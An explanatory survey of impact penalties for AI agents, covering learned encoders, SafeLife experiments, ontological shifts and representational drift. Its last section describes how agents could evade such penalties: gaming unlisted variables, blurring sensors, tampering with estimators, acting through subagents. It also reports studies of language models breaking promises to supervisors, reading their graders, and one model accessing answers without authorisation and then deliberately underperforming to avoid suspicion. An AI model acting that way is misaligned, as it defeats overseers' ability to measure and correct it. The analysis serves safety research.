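Other encoders learn to predict reward, or the value of a state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there. Theorists describe the ideal result in two main ways. A world model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the correct expected reward for every policy under consideration, whatever else it gets wrong. Bisimulation is a rule for deciding which states an encoder can merge without losing anything about reward. Two states s and t are bisimilar if, for every action a,

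r(s, a) = r(t, a), and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a) for every group C of bisimilar states.

The two states give the same immediate reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of states that are equivalent in this sense.

Suppose the room's state consists of the box's position and the vase's condition, and the robot earns 1 for delivering the box and nothing otherwise. For any position p, the states (p, whole) and (p, broken) give the same reward for every action. If the vase does not affect how the box moves, every action also leads to the same next position. The two states are then bisimilar, and an encoder that merges them loses no information about the task. If the robot breaks the vase and the box ends up where it would have been in the baseline, the two outcomes have the same embedding, so the penalty is zero for any μ.

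Breaking the vase would add to the penalty if the shards could puncture the robot's tyres. But the penalty would then depend on the delay in delivering the box, which the reward already discourages. If the robot had solid tyres, the penalty would still be zero, even though the owner had lost the same vase.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a game for testing how well agents avoid side effects, says that the patterns used to score side effects must be neutral to the agent's reward function, because otherwise teaching the agent to avoid side effects would be trivial. An encoder that kept only what bisimulation requires could therefore drop the patterns that the benchmark scores, unless they obstructed the agent. Hand-built models have a similar weakness. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because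 its designers had modelled only what it needed to deliver the box. The paper proposes that people rearrange the robot's surroundings, which can protect the rug without adding it to the robot's model.

Adding the impact penalty to the reward does not by itself make the encoder distinguish whole vases from broken ones. If the penalty is computed from an embedding that merges the two, it is the same for both, and the combined reward provides no training signal for separating them. That signal has to come from somewhere else, such as a reward for an earlier task that involved handling vases, as in the training sequence that the 2019 AUP paper suggested.

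An encoder trained on reward may still happen to represent the vase, because the loss doesn't require it to merge the two states. But training on reward can fail to make an encoder represent even the variables that the reward depends on. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) gave agents tasks with a hidden state that they could work out from the symbols they had seen, such as whether the number of 1s so far was even. The agents chose about half the symbols and earned a reward if the sequence ended in an acceptable state. Allchin then probed their networks for the hidden state. In one difficult class of tasks, where no symbol takes two different states to the same next state, agents failed the probe on 86 of 103 tasks.

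Most of those agents also earned little reward, and the agents that earned high reward had usually learned the state it required. Allchin did not test variables that the reward ignores, so any conclusion about side effects is only an inference. Still, if training often misses variables that the reward depends on, it seems unlikely to reliably preserve ones that the reward ignores.

Adding a prediction task helped in one of these experiments, which involved counting in fives. An extra symbol revealed the hidden state on 10% of steps and was random otherwise. The probe beat guessing by 38 percentage points with the extra symbols alone, and by 47 when the agent also had to predict them. Many world models already combine objectives. For example, *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds losses for reconstruction, reward and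 whether the episode has ended. A combined loss can preserve information about the vase because reconstruction needs it, even though the reward doesn't depend on it, but in a short embedding that information still competes for space with everything else.

### The SafeLife experiments of 2020

The best-known test of an impact penalty with a learned encoder comes from *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), which applied AUP to SafeLife, an environment based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The levels also contain fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward. Earlier tests of AUP used worlds with dozens of states, but SafeLife has billions, so learning a separate random reward for each state was infeasible.

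Turner and colleagues first let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps. They shrank the recorded screens, converted them to grayscale, and used them to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns by reconstructing its input. The encoder reduced each screen to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward, so the agent's one auxiliary goal was to reach screens for which the encoder's output was high. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how well each action served this goal. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the game's reward minus the AUP penalty.

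A variant called AUP<sub>proj</sub> had no encoder. Its auxiliary reward was a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in the shrunken screen, much like the random goals over camera pixels that Turner had described in the exchange with Krakovna.

The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the one that would have developed without the agent. Zero is perfect, and disturbing one pattern typically adds about 4. The agents never had access to this score. The table gives each version's score as a percentage of the score of an agent trained the same way without a penalty.

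| Task | Goal from the encoder | Goal from random pixel weights |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 27.8% | slight reduction, no figure given |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about 100% |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | slightly worse than with the encoder |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 52% |

(On the last task, one sentence in the paper says that AUP<sub>proj</sub> did extremely poorly, which doesn't fit the 52% reported a few lines later or the paper's discussion, which says it worked well there.)

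Turner and colleagues also tested a plain distance between states, which penalised every cell that differed from the start of the level. It led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where almost nothing moves on its own. In the fourth task, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent usually earned no reward.

The experiment shows that a penalty can protect patterns that neither the reward nor the auxiliary goal specifies. This was an advance, and on the fourth task the penalised agent even earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward. The experiment is much weaker evidence that the learned encoder was responsible, because the penalty weight also differed. The paper lists a final weight of 0.1 for AUP and 0.001 for AUP<sub>proj</sub>. These weights are not directly comparable, since the two goals may produce rewards of different sizes, but the experiment cannot separate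 the effect of the encoder from that of the weight.

The results also varied with the randomly generated levels. On the first task, the default version of AUP had 27.8% of the ordinary agent's side effects in the main experiment, but just over half in a later comparison of settings.

Turner and colleagues also did not report whether the encoder's single number was related to the green patterns. It probably did not track individual patterns, because it had to summarise a whole screen after the conversion to brightness had removed the colour that distinguishes green cells from the others. As in the 2019 AUP paper, they attributed the reduction in damage to correlations between an agent's abilities to achieve different goals. They also suspected that the penalty acted as an extra training signal that helped the agent learn the task. If so, some of the reduction may have come from more efficient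 play. On the fourth task, the penalised agent's episodes were a third shorter, which left less time to disturb anything. On the third task, though, its episodes were much longer and it still did less damage.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and colleagues tried embeddings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, using random weights between 0 and 1 to turn the longer ones into a reward. Larger embeddings led to more side effects in most settings, although they might be expected to work better if the encoder mattered because of the information it kept. Turner and colleagues attributed the result to longer embeddings producing goals that were harder to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this makes it impossible to tell the effect of a larger embedding from the effect of a badly learned goal. In a post with the same title as the paper, Turner listed the result among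 the open questions, because more features might have been expected to make the penalty more sensible.

### Penalties since then

Later penalties in the AUP family have done little to answer that question. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still penalises changes in Q-values relative to doing nothing for one step. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses scores that language models give to proposed actions, not distances between embeddings. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly focused on evaluation.

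As of late 2026, there seems to be no published impact penalty that measures deviation from a baseline in the embedding space of a pretrained vision or language model. The most similar method may be the one in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025), which helps agents learn skills that people want. It compares the embedding of the current image with the embeddings of two texts, one describing desirable behaviour and the other undesirable behaviour. The state scores 1 if the image is closer to the first text, and a different fixed value otherwise. This method has no baseline, and it requires someone to specify the bad outcome, which a general impact measure was supposed to avoid.

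Comparing the embeddings of two images would avoid the naming. *WAM-RL* (2026) does something similar for a different purpose, rewarding a robot when what happens matches its world model's prediction. On a simulated plant-watering task, the success rate was 21% with distances between pixels, 19% with distances between patterns of motion, and 16% and 17% with the embeddings of two pretrained vision models, DINO and V-JEPA 2. Without this training it was 19%. These differences are too small to rank the methods with much confidence, and matching a prediction is different from having little impact on the world. At most, the results provide no evidence that pretrained embeddings are automatically better for measuring distance.

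Another line of work estimates reversibility from the order of events. If broken vases always come after whole ones in an agent's experience, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises existing versions for using a single threshold for every situation and a fixed time window, which hides slower ways of returning to an earlier state. The method also needs a representation that distinguishes whole vases from broken ones, because an agent cannot learn the order of two states that its encoder has merged.

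### Checking what an encoder has kept

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested whether an agent that performs well must have an adequate picture of its surroundings. They used three simple simulated machines: a pendulum, a cart with a pole, and a jointed arm. They call a world model faithful if predicting the next embedding gives the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding what happens, and if any two situations with the same embedding have the same underlying state.

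The second condition would ensure that every change of state changes the embedding. That is too strict for an impact measure in a real room, where the underlying state includes the air molecules. The state in the simulations had only a few variables, so irrelevant detail of this kind would do little to explain a model's failure to meet the condition there.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested DreamerV3, which learns from reconstruction and reward; TD-MPC2, which learns from reward without reconstruction; and LeWM, which uses neither. None of them solved its task by modelling the environment faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predicted embeddings were inaccurate after only a few steps. Models that learned from images had particular trouble with velocities. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between reward and the accuracy of predicted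 embeddings was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

They then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate reward and choose actions, and planned with its predicted embeddings alone. For the pendulum and the cart, the versions trained on images did far worse, so the missing parts had been compensating for poor predictions. This matters for any penalty that an agent computes before acting, although the experiment did not test impact measures. A penalty that compares predicted embeddings would inherit their errors, and training for the task would not correct the penalty.

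A model can also predict accurately while its state representation is uninformative. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write a summary of the situation and then predict what they will observe next. If the model can still read the full history when it makes the prediction, the summary can be the same useless sentence every time without reducing accuracy. Gao and colleagues therefore make the model predict from the summary instead of the full history. In text-based games, this maintained the accuracy of one-step predictions and improved the summaries by up to 57%. But their definition of an adequate summary requires only information relevant to the next observation, so an adequate summary could omit a vase that the agent broke in another room.

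Probes examine the embedding directly, but someone has to choose what to look for. Zhang took the ball's true position from the game's memory, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the simulator's variables. A designer with labelled photographs of whole and broken vases could run the same test on a household robot, but only for objects that somebody had thought to label. A decoder trained afterwards, like the one used with LeWorldModel, partly avoids this problem. Someone comparing its picture with the real room might notice that the vase was missing from the picture without having listed vases in advance, if the loss was visible and they happened to look.

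## When the agent's world model changes

In the examples so far, the robot has kept one description of the world, whether a designer wrote it or training produced it. A robot that keeps learning may replace its description with a better one. If the new world model contains different kinds of things, such as quantum fields instead of atoms, the robot has undergone an ontological shift. A penalty written in the old terms may then not correspond to anything in the new model.

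### Missing atoms and extra causes

Yudkowsky described two simple penalties that could work well in training and stop working after such a change in the agent's world model. One adds up the distance between where each atom ends up and where it would have been if the agent had taken a default "null" action. While the agent's model contains atoms, demolishing a house gets a larger penalty than painting its door. Suppose the agent then adopts a model whose basic objects are quarks. A program that looks for atoms in this model finds none, so the sum is zero for both painting and demolition.

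The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* shows how such a lookup might fail. It describes a model that stores each atom as a record of its atomic number (6 for carbon) and the atoms bonded to it. A program could measure diamond by counting the 6s bonded to four other 6s. Once the agent learns nuclear physics, its model represents carbon as a nucleus with six protons, and there may be no 6s to count. Forbidding the agent to believe in anything but atoms would not help much, because its simplest explanation of quantum experiments would then be an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's camera shows. The atom penalty would no longer be zero, but it would protect the atoms of a computer that doesn't exist.

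Yudkowsky's other penalty counts the variables that an act affects. Suppose the robot's early model has 50 variables with few causal links between them. The short path through the vase affects five variables, and the detour affects two. With the rewards of 10 and 9 from the earlier example and μ = 1, the short path scores 5 and the detour scores 7, so the robot takes the detour. The robot then learns that every moving object exerts a tiny gravitational force on everything else. Both routes now affect all 50 variables, so the short path scores −40 and the detour −41, and the robot takes the short path and breaks the vase.

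Whether the robot moves at all depends on the baseline. Compared with a world in which the robot never ran, standing still also affects everything, because even a decision moves electrons in the robot's circuits. Compared with the robot's own inaction, standing still scores zero, so the robot freezes. Its designers would notice and might lower μ to 0.1. The short path would then yield 5 and the detour 4, so the robot would move again, taking the short path and breaking the vase.

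In both cases, tests during training would not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky worried that the change might come only after the agent had become too intelligent to shut down. The argument about causal links applies to penalties based on whether a variable is affected, and penalties that compare probabilities largely avoid it. The argument about missing atoms applies more broadly, to any penalty that refers to the contents of the agent's model.

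The agent's world model can change even without a discovery of new physics. *Ontology identification* points out that an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what diamonds are. The agent might also revise its own features to predict better, as Lindner and colleagues warned. In their example, an agent forecasts demand for an online shop, and broad totals work better than a separate model of each customer. If the agent began tracking each customer's purchases on its own, and the penalty counted changed features, a price cut that used to change one total might now change the features for 10,000 customers.

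### A distance for every model

For the sake of argument, Yudkowsky considered a possible remedy that would define a distance d<sub>m</sub>(o, o′) between any two outcomes o and o′ for every model m the agent could hold. A plan's penalty would be proportional to the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of the null action.

In a model made of atoms, this function should increase as atoms move, and in a model made of quarks it should give about the same value for the same event. In a model made of quantum fields, it should still roughly measure the motion of particles, rather than reach its maximum whenever two outcomes differ at all. It should also work for models that contain no physics, such as chess positions or a room divided into small cubes, so that developers can observe the penalty's effects while the agent is still weak.

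The standard rules for distances (zero from an outcome to itself, the same in both directions, and never longer than a route through a third outcome) rule out little. They allow a distance of 1 between any two different outcomes in every model, which again gives every act the same penalty.

The distances between states can't always stay the same when the agent learns more, though that seems like a natural requirement. Suppose the old model has one state for "air in the room" and the new model distinguishes ordinary air from poisonous gas. The old distance between the two was zero because they were the same state. If that distance carries over, releasing the gas still adds nothing to the impact score. New distinctions therefore have to be able to add to the score, and the designer still has to decide which ones should.

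A designer could instead keep the old description for the penalty and let the agent predict with any model. The designer then needs a way to translate the new model's states into the old terms. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for values that would also suit a penalty: an agent that learns X consists of Y should treat Y as it treated X. For example, someone who valued heat should value the disordered motion of particles after learning that heat is that motion. By the same rule, a penalty on moving atoms becomes a penalty on moving the clusters of quarks and electrons that make up atoms.

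Stuart Armstrong described similar continuity in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). Relativity changed the concept of energy but left it recognisable. When physicists gave up the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, they extended the results that had relied on it into a new framework rather than discarding them all.

The default rule is less helpful when one category in the old model turns out to cover two different things. Arbital gives the example of people who valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as a single kind of warmth, then learned that the two have little in common. In *ontology identification*, the difficult case is carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Physics does not determine whether a diamond made of it should count. The agent could ask its programmers, but if its instructions define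 programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it first has to work out what a programmer is in the new model.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc proposed a way to calculate the translation. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For each action a, table T<sup>a</sup> gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent's actions and sensors stay the same when the model changes.

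The translation is a map φ that assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is a utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state is the average of U over that distribution. A second map ψ goes from the old states to the new ones. De Blanc chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it in the new model. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps minimise

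Σ<sub>a</sub> KL(T<sub>1</sub><sup>a</sup> ‖ ψT<sub>0</sub><sup>a</sup>φ) + KL(A<sub>1</sub> ‖ A<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>a</sub> KL(T<sub>0</sub><sup>a</sup> ‖ φT<sub>1</sub><sup>a</sup>ψ) + KL(A<sub>0</sub> ‖ A<sub>1</sub>ψ)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the starting states. (The printed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, but the text describes the version given here.)

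De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes its corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs of a simple search matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new center square with the two old middle squares with nearly equal probabilities (0.503 and 0.496). The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope. The uncertainty about the center square is harmless here only because both old middle squares had a utility of zero.

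When a new state falls between old ones, the penalty can easily give those old states different scores. Suppose the old model has two states for a vase, "whole" and "broken", with penalties of 0 and 1. A sensor under the vase reads dry if the vase is whole and wet if the vase is broken. The new model adds a third state, "cracked", in which the sensor reads wet half the time. The robot can only wait, which changes nothing.

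Two solutions fit equally well, each with a total divergence of about 2.18, compared with about 2.48 if the crack counts as half broken. In one, "cracked" corresponds to "broken" with probability 0.21, and in its mirror image, with probability 0.79. The penalty for cracking the vase is therefore either 0.21 or 0.79, depending on where the search starts.

Giving the robot another action breaks the tie.

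| What the robot can do | Translated penalty for cracking the vase |
|---|---|
| Wait | 0.21 or 0.79 |
| Wait, or smash the vase whatever its condition | 0.21 |
| Wait, or replace it with a whole one whatever its condition | 0.79 |

Smashing always leads to "broken", so it favours the solution in which "broken" has an exact counterpart in the new model and the crack belongs mostly with "whole". Replacement favours the reverse. De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, so the owner's opinion of cracked vases doesn't affect it. This restriction is sensible for finding corresponding states, but it means the method can't settle a question about value.

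The same requirement makes state labels irrelevant. Suppose tipping a tray breaks either an heirloom or a replica at random, and the robot's sensors register only a crash. If the two outcomes have the same consequences in the model, the method could swap them and assign the heirloom's penalty to the replica.

Computing an impact penalty also requires translating the baseline. If the vase was already cracked and the robot leaves it alone, translating the actual state and the baseline separately gives each a 21% chance of "broken". The two translations then differ about a third of the time, so doing nothing incurs a penalty of about 0.34. Comparing the two probability distributions instead of pairs of states would reduce the penalty to zero. De Blanc called the translation method ad hoc and computationally impractical for large ontologies.

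### Turner's thought experiments

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) draws a different lesson from ontological shifts, which is that impact is not primarily about the state of the world. Turner asks readers to imagine that they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day, and that they then receive a $20,000 bonus. Turner predicts that the bonus would feel as important as it normally would. Another example is someone who reads a physics textbook and concludes that love cannot exist because there are only particles. Turner went through a similar crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis ended.

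The theory that impact is a change in our ability to get what we want fits two cases that are hard to explain if our sense of impact is a function of the world state. In the first, the bonus feels the same even when we are confused about what things are made of, because it still buys the same things. If our sense of impact were a function that changed with our ontology, that confusion should affect it. In the second, Turner's crisis about particles did affect his sense of impact, though it should not have if the function stayed fixed. The theory fits this case too, because someone who doubts that anything is worth wanting can't tell what would help.

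The bonus example supports less than this, because someone who forgets about molecules still has a model that contains money, rent and shops. If the person also forgot what money was, the $20,000 would presumably feel like very little. Turner partly allows for this by noting that an ontology has to be able to represent what you care about. The example therefore suggests that felt impact doesn't depend on details finer than the things we care about, which is a narrower claim than that it doesn't depend on ontology. The evidence is also thin, consisting of a prediction about how readers will feel and one person's memory.

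John Wentworth raised a more serious difficulty in a comment to TurnTrout. An expected utility maximiser maximises E[u(X)], where X is a set of variables in its world model. X can include things that don't exist, since some people believe in ghosts and care whether the ghosts are happy. If an AI is supposed to preserve people's ability to achieve a high E[u(X)], it can do so by preserving their ability to convince themselves that the ghosts are happy. If it is supposed to preserve u(X) itself, it is unclear what that means when no ghosts exist.

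Turner agreed and added the case of someone who is about to drive off a cliff and will realise it if they keep thinking. The realisation would lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so an AI protecting that estimate would distract them. Turner said the theory was not ready to serve as an explicit objective, and that AUP tries to avoid the problem by penalising an agent for disempowering behaviour. But AUP's auxiliary goals also refer to things in the world, so a goal such as "vase intact" needs translating when the robot's model changes, just as the atom penalty does.

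Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why one should start with what people mean by "impact" rather than with cases where an AI does something undesirable. Turner replied that starting with "impact" was mostly a choice of exposition, because people's intuitions about it happen to be clear and lead to the right behaviour. This seems less true of the ghosts than of the bonus.

Goals about camera pixels are less affected when the world model changes, because the image format stays the same whatever the robot believes about the world. De Blanc mentions this solution for agents in general but finds it unsatisfactory, because people care about the world and a sensor signal is only a proxy for it.

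### Whether concepts stay put in trained models

Ontological shifts in physics have been rare, but a neural network changes with every training step. Recent studies of language models give some idea of how a measurement defined on a network's internals behaves as the network changes, although none tested an impact penalty.

Tying an impact measure to particular neurons looks like a bad idea. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of the Python programming language, such as the keyword "for", through the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each element, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it. Grammar constrains what comes after 16 of the elements, and the model had mostly stopped improving at those predictions after 4% of training. But for all 169, the set of neurons was still changing at the end. Removing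 the sets found at the 4% mark from the final model did damage statistically indistinguishable from that of removing random neurons. Linear probes could still identify the elements almost perfectly. This was a single training run of one model, but *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) similarly found that word embeddings kept shifting long after their relationship to linguistic features had stabilised, at about 15% of training.

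In these cases the model keeps the same concept but encodes it differently, so they are not strictly ontological shifts. A penalty that reads the old neurons would still fail.

A direction across many neurons can be more durable. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in four models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating the two kinds of request had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' accuracy on the main test changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to keep a fixed measure. But the accuracy score measures only how well a probe ranks requests, and a penalty must also be the right size because the agent weighs it against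 reward. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of harmless requests that sounded harmful, so reusing a probe unchanged can carry over its errors.

How a model's representations change seems to depend on the kind of further training. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), training a model to rate words substantially changed which concepts it represented most like people do, while training it on questions and answers mostly reinforced the existing pattern. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compared successive versions of a model and found the largest change when developers first trained it on example responses. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953, then levelled off. In a separate model, 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning produced no detectable trend in probe accuracy. But the researchers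 refitted that probe as the model changed, so the result doesn't show whether the original probe would have kept working.

Models also acquire new concepts. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, features that track individual words and surface patterns tend to form before abstract ones. The survey warns that an explanation tested on one version of a model may not hold for another. A penalty built on an early version could therefore have no feature for a distinction the model learns later.

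Training may also use an impact penalty to change the network. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that the score from a frozen probe can then fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Refitting the probe after each update can help, but for a household robot this requires new labelled examples, such as whole, cracked and broken vases. If the robot has meanwhile learned to recognise poisonous gas, refitting the vase probe will not add gas to the penalty.

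## How an agent could exploit the description

An impact penalty gives an agent a reason to look for plans with low impact scores. Some plans score low because they change very little, and others because the description omits what they change. Both kinds earn the agent the same reward, so it can settle on a plan that exploits an omission its designers never noticed.

### Drift and deliberate evasion

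An agent can end up in such a gap without knowing anything about the penalty. Suppose a robot learns by trial and error, and the penalty counts the vases that its camera shows as broken. Sometimes the robot happens to be reversing when it hits a vase, and the camera misses the damage. Those runs earn more reward than runs where the camera records the damage, so training makes reversing more common through drift. A more capable robot might work out that the penalty depends on the camera and plan its route to keep the damage out of view, which is deliberate evasion. If someone fits a second camera at the back and tells both robots, the evading robot will change its route at once, while the drifting robot will keep reversing until further training teaches it not to.

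In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models to find out how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a company leadership that wants honesty, and the other reversed the preferences. The models were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking that promise.

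A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. The gap was smaller for an earlier version from the same run, at 40% and 24%. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, though in Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 to 15. So drift may sometimes turn into deliberate evasion as training continues.

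These experiments did not include an impact penalty, so they are evidence about evasion only by analogy. A model with the same tendency might avoid side effects only where it expected the penalty to register them. The best evidence about drift, which comes from planners and learned reward models, is also by analogy.

### Unlisted variables

The chemical plant's release of poison, when the penalty counted only mass, was an effect in an unlisted variable. A large change is harder to notice when it leaves every listed variable at its baseline value. Suppose the list records the position, colour and condition of every vase. If a robot breaks an heirloom and puts a shop-bought copy in its place, the impact score is zero. With the earlier rewards of 10 for the short path and 9 for the detour, the robot will do this if replacing the vase reduces its reward by less than 1.

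The usual remedy is to list more features. Suppose each harmful plan disturbs a random 1% of the features that someone might list. The chance that a given plan disturbs none of the features on a list of 500 is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. An agent that compares 1,000 such plans will therefore find about seven that score zero, and it will prefer them to the rest. With 2,000 features, the chance falls to about two in a billion. This arithmetic supports Armstrong and Levinstein, who expected evasion to become rapidly harder as the list grew.

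But it supports them only against drift, because it assumes that plans disturb features at random. The robot with the heirloom instead chose a copy that matched the list. Armstrong and Levinstein relied on the list to stop an AI before it could set every variable at will. That works only if taking control disturbs something on the list, which is hard to check in advance when the agent knows what the list contains.

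### Steering chaotic systems

If the state description includes every air molecule, nearly every act gets the maximum impact score, which can paralyse an agent but can also let it exploit the description. Suppose an AI that runs a farm can get a reward of 10 by irrigating its fields, or 10.1 by steering a storm over them and flooding the neighbours. Both acts change where almost every air molecule ends up, so both have an impact of 1. If the penalty weight μ is 3, irrigation yields 7 after the penalty and the storm yields 7.1. Raising μ lowers both by the same amount, so the AI steers the storm whenever μ is low enough for it to act at all.

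Comparing probabilities instead of outcomes closes this gap, but the comparison is only as accurate as the model that supplies the probabilities. Suppose the agent plans with an accurate weather model, which puts the chance of a flood at 90% if it seeds the clouds and 1% if it doesn't. The designers calculate the penalty with an older, simpler model, which gives 1% either way. The penalty for seeding the clouds is then zero, even though the agent's own model predicts that doing so will probably cause a flood. Designers might well choose to keep the older model, since freezing it protects the penalty from changes in the agent's ontology.

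Using the AI's own forecasts to calculate the penalty removes the mismatch, but Lindner and colleagues warned that an AI with very good foresight may then do nothing. The designers could also limit the AI's ability to predict weather so that it cannot steer storms, but a farm needs forecasts.

An agent could also exploit a measure that ignores small changes in probability. Suppose the measure ignores changes below one percentage point and compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. A hundred actions that each add 0.9 points would raise the chance of a flood from 1% to 91% without penalty. Comparing the result with a world in which the agent had never acted would catch this, but Naiff and Goel point out that such a baseline rewards the agent for undoing its earlier effects, even if people have come to rely on them.

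### Changing what the measure reads

Armstrong and Levinstein note that the AI calculates its own penalty, using its own probability estimates, and ask what would happen if it modified the part that makes those estimates. They are not fully convinced by the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions were committed to it too, because much depends on how the program identifies the estimator. If the definition amounts to "the output of that box over there", anything that alters the box alters the penalty. They raise the same worry about how inputs are processed before they reach the estimator.

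For example, the robot's software might shrink each camera image before the estimator receives it. If the robot shrinks the images further, whole and broken vases will look alike, even though the estimator and the list of variables haven't changed. A robot that is allowed to lower its camera resolution to save power could also drift toward a very low one, because runs at that resolution incurred fewer penalties.

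Naiff and Goel found very little research on agents tampering with their own world models. They think the incentive to do this is even stronger than the better-known incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because escaping the penalty helps an agent achieve its goals in the real world as well as improving its score. Their argument seems right only for narrow tampering, where the agent distorts what the penalty uses and keeps an accurate model for planning. A robot that came to predict that vases never break, and planned with that prediction, would not expect shards and would drive into them. It gains most from narrow tampering, which is a reason to make planning and the penalty share one model. However, a shared model will change as the robot learns, and the penalty must then be translated to fit the changed model.

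A designer could also require the agent to score each plan with the estimator it has before the plan begins. The plan "blur the camera, then break the vase" would then get the full penalty, because that estimator predicts a broken vase. This works only if the penalty is based on the predicted state of the vase. If it is based on the predicted camera image, the plan still gets a low penalty, because the agent correctly predicts a blurred image with no visible damage.

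Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's judgments of impact without changing the agent's world model. They acknowledge that the agent may learn to manipulate the classifier. Some language models already look for information about how they are scored. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests. They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Of these examples, this is probably the closest to an agent managing what its overseers observe.

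### Acting through another agent

AUP penalises changes in what the agent could achieve, so using it requires deciding what counts as the agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) explores the consequences in a grid world. A robot starts beside the parts of a second robot, the subagent. The first robot earns its reward when any robot steps on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and it is worth less the longer this takes. The penalty measures how much the first robot's ability to achieve that goal has changed.

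Suppose the penalty compares each action with doing nothing for one step. The first robot builds the subagent and programs it to stand still for two turns and then act freely. Switching it on does not change the first robot's quickest route to the red button, so there is no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, which always has zero penalty, so the penalty does not restrict the subagent.

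A baseline in which the first robot never acts is stricter, but the robot can still get around the penalty if it applies to gains in ability. In one layout, the robot starts eight moves from the red button. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the auxiliary goal is worth 0.43 from there and 0.90 from one move away. The robot therefore has to take a long detour to the blue button to avoid coming too close to the red one, but the subagent can take the short route past the red button because the first robot is still eight moves away.

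The penalty still partly limits what the subagent can do. If the subagent were about to step on the red button, the first robot could achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting, so the penalty would rise. The measure therefore still discourages changes to what the goal is about, but it no longer discourages gaining the power to make those changes.

Penalties for losing abilities are harder to evade with a subagent. If the first robot gives the subagent the only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and it is penalized unless the subagent would go there on command. Armstrong concluded that subagents undermine AUP, which was meant to limit power, much more than relative reachability, which was meant to preserve options. Naiff and Goel add that power gained through a subagent can weaken relative reachability indirectly, since a very powerful agent can do a lot of damage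 while keeping its options open.

The natural response, counting the subagent's abilities as the first robot's own, would require a rule for what a subagent is. Armstrong asks how such a rule would treat a boulder rolling past the red button, since momentum keeps the boulder from turning towards the button just as the subagent's program keeps it from doing so. In the extreme case, the first robot sits in a box inside the subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. Together they are in effect the original robot with fewer restrictions, but the penalty covers only the robot in the box.

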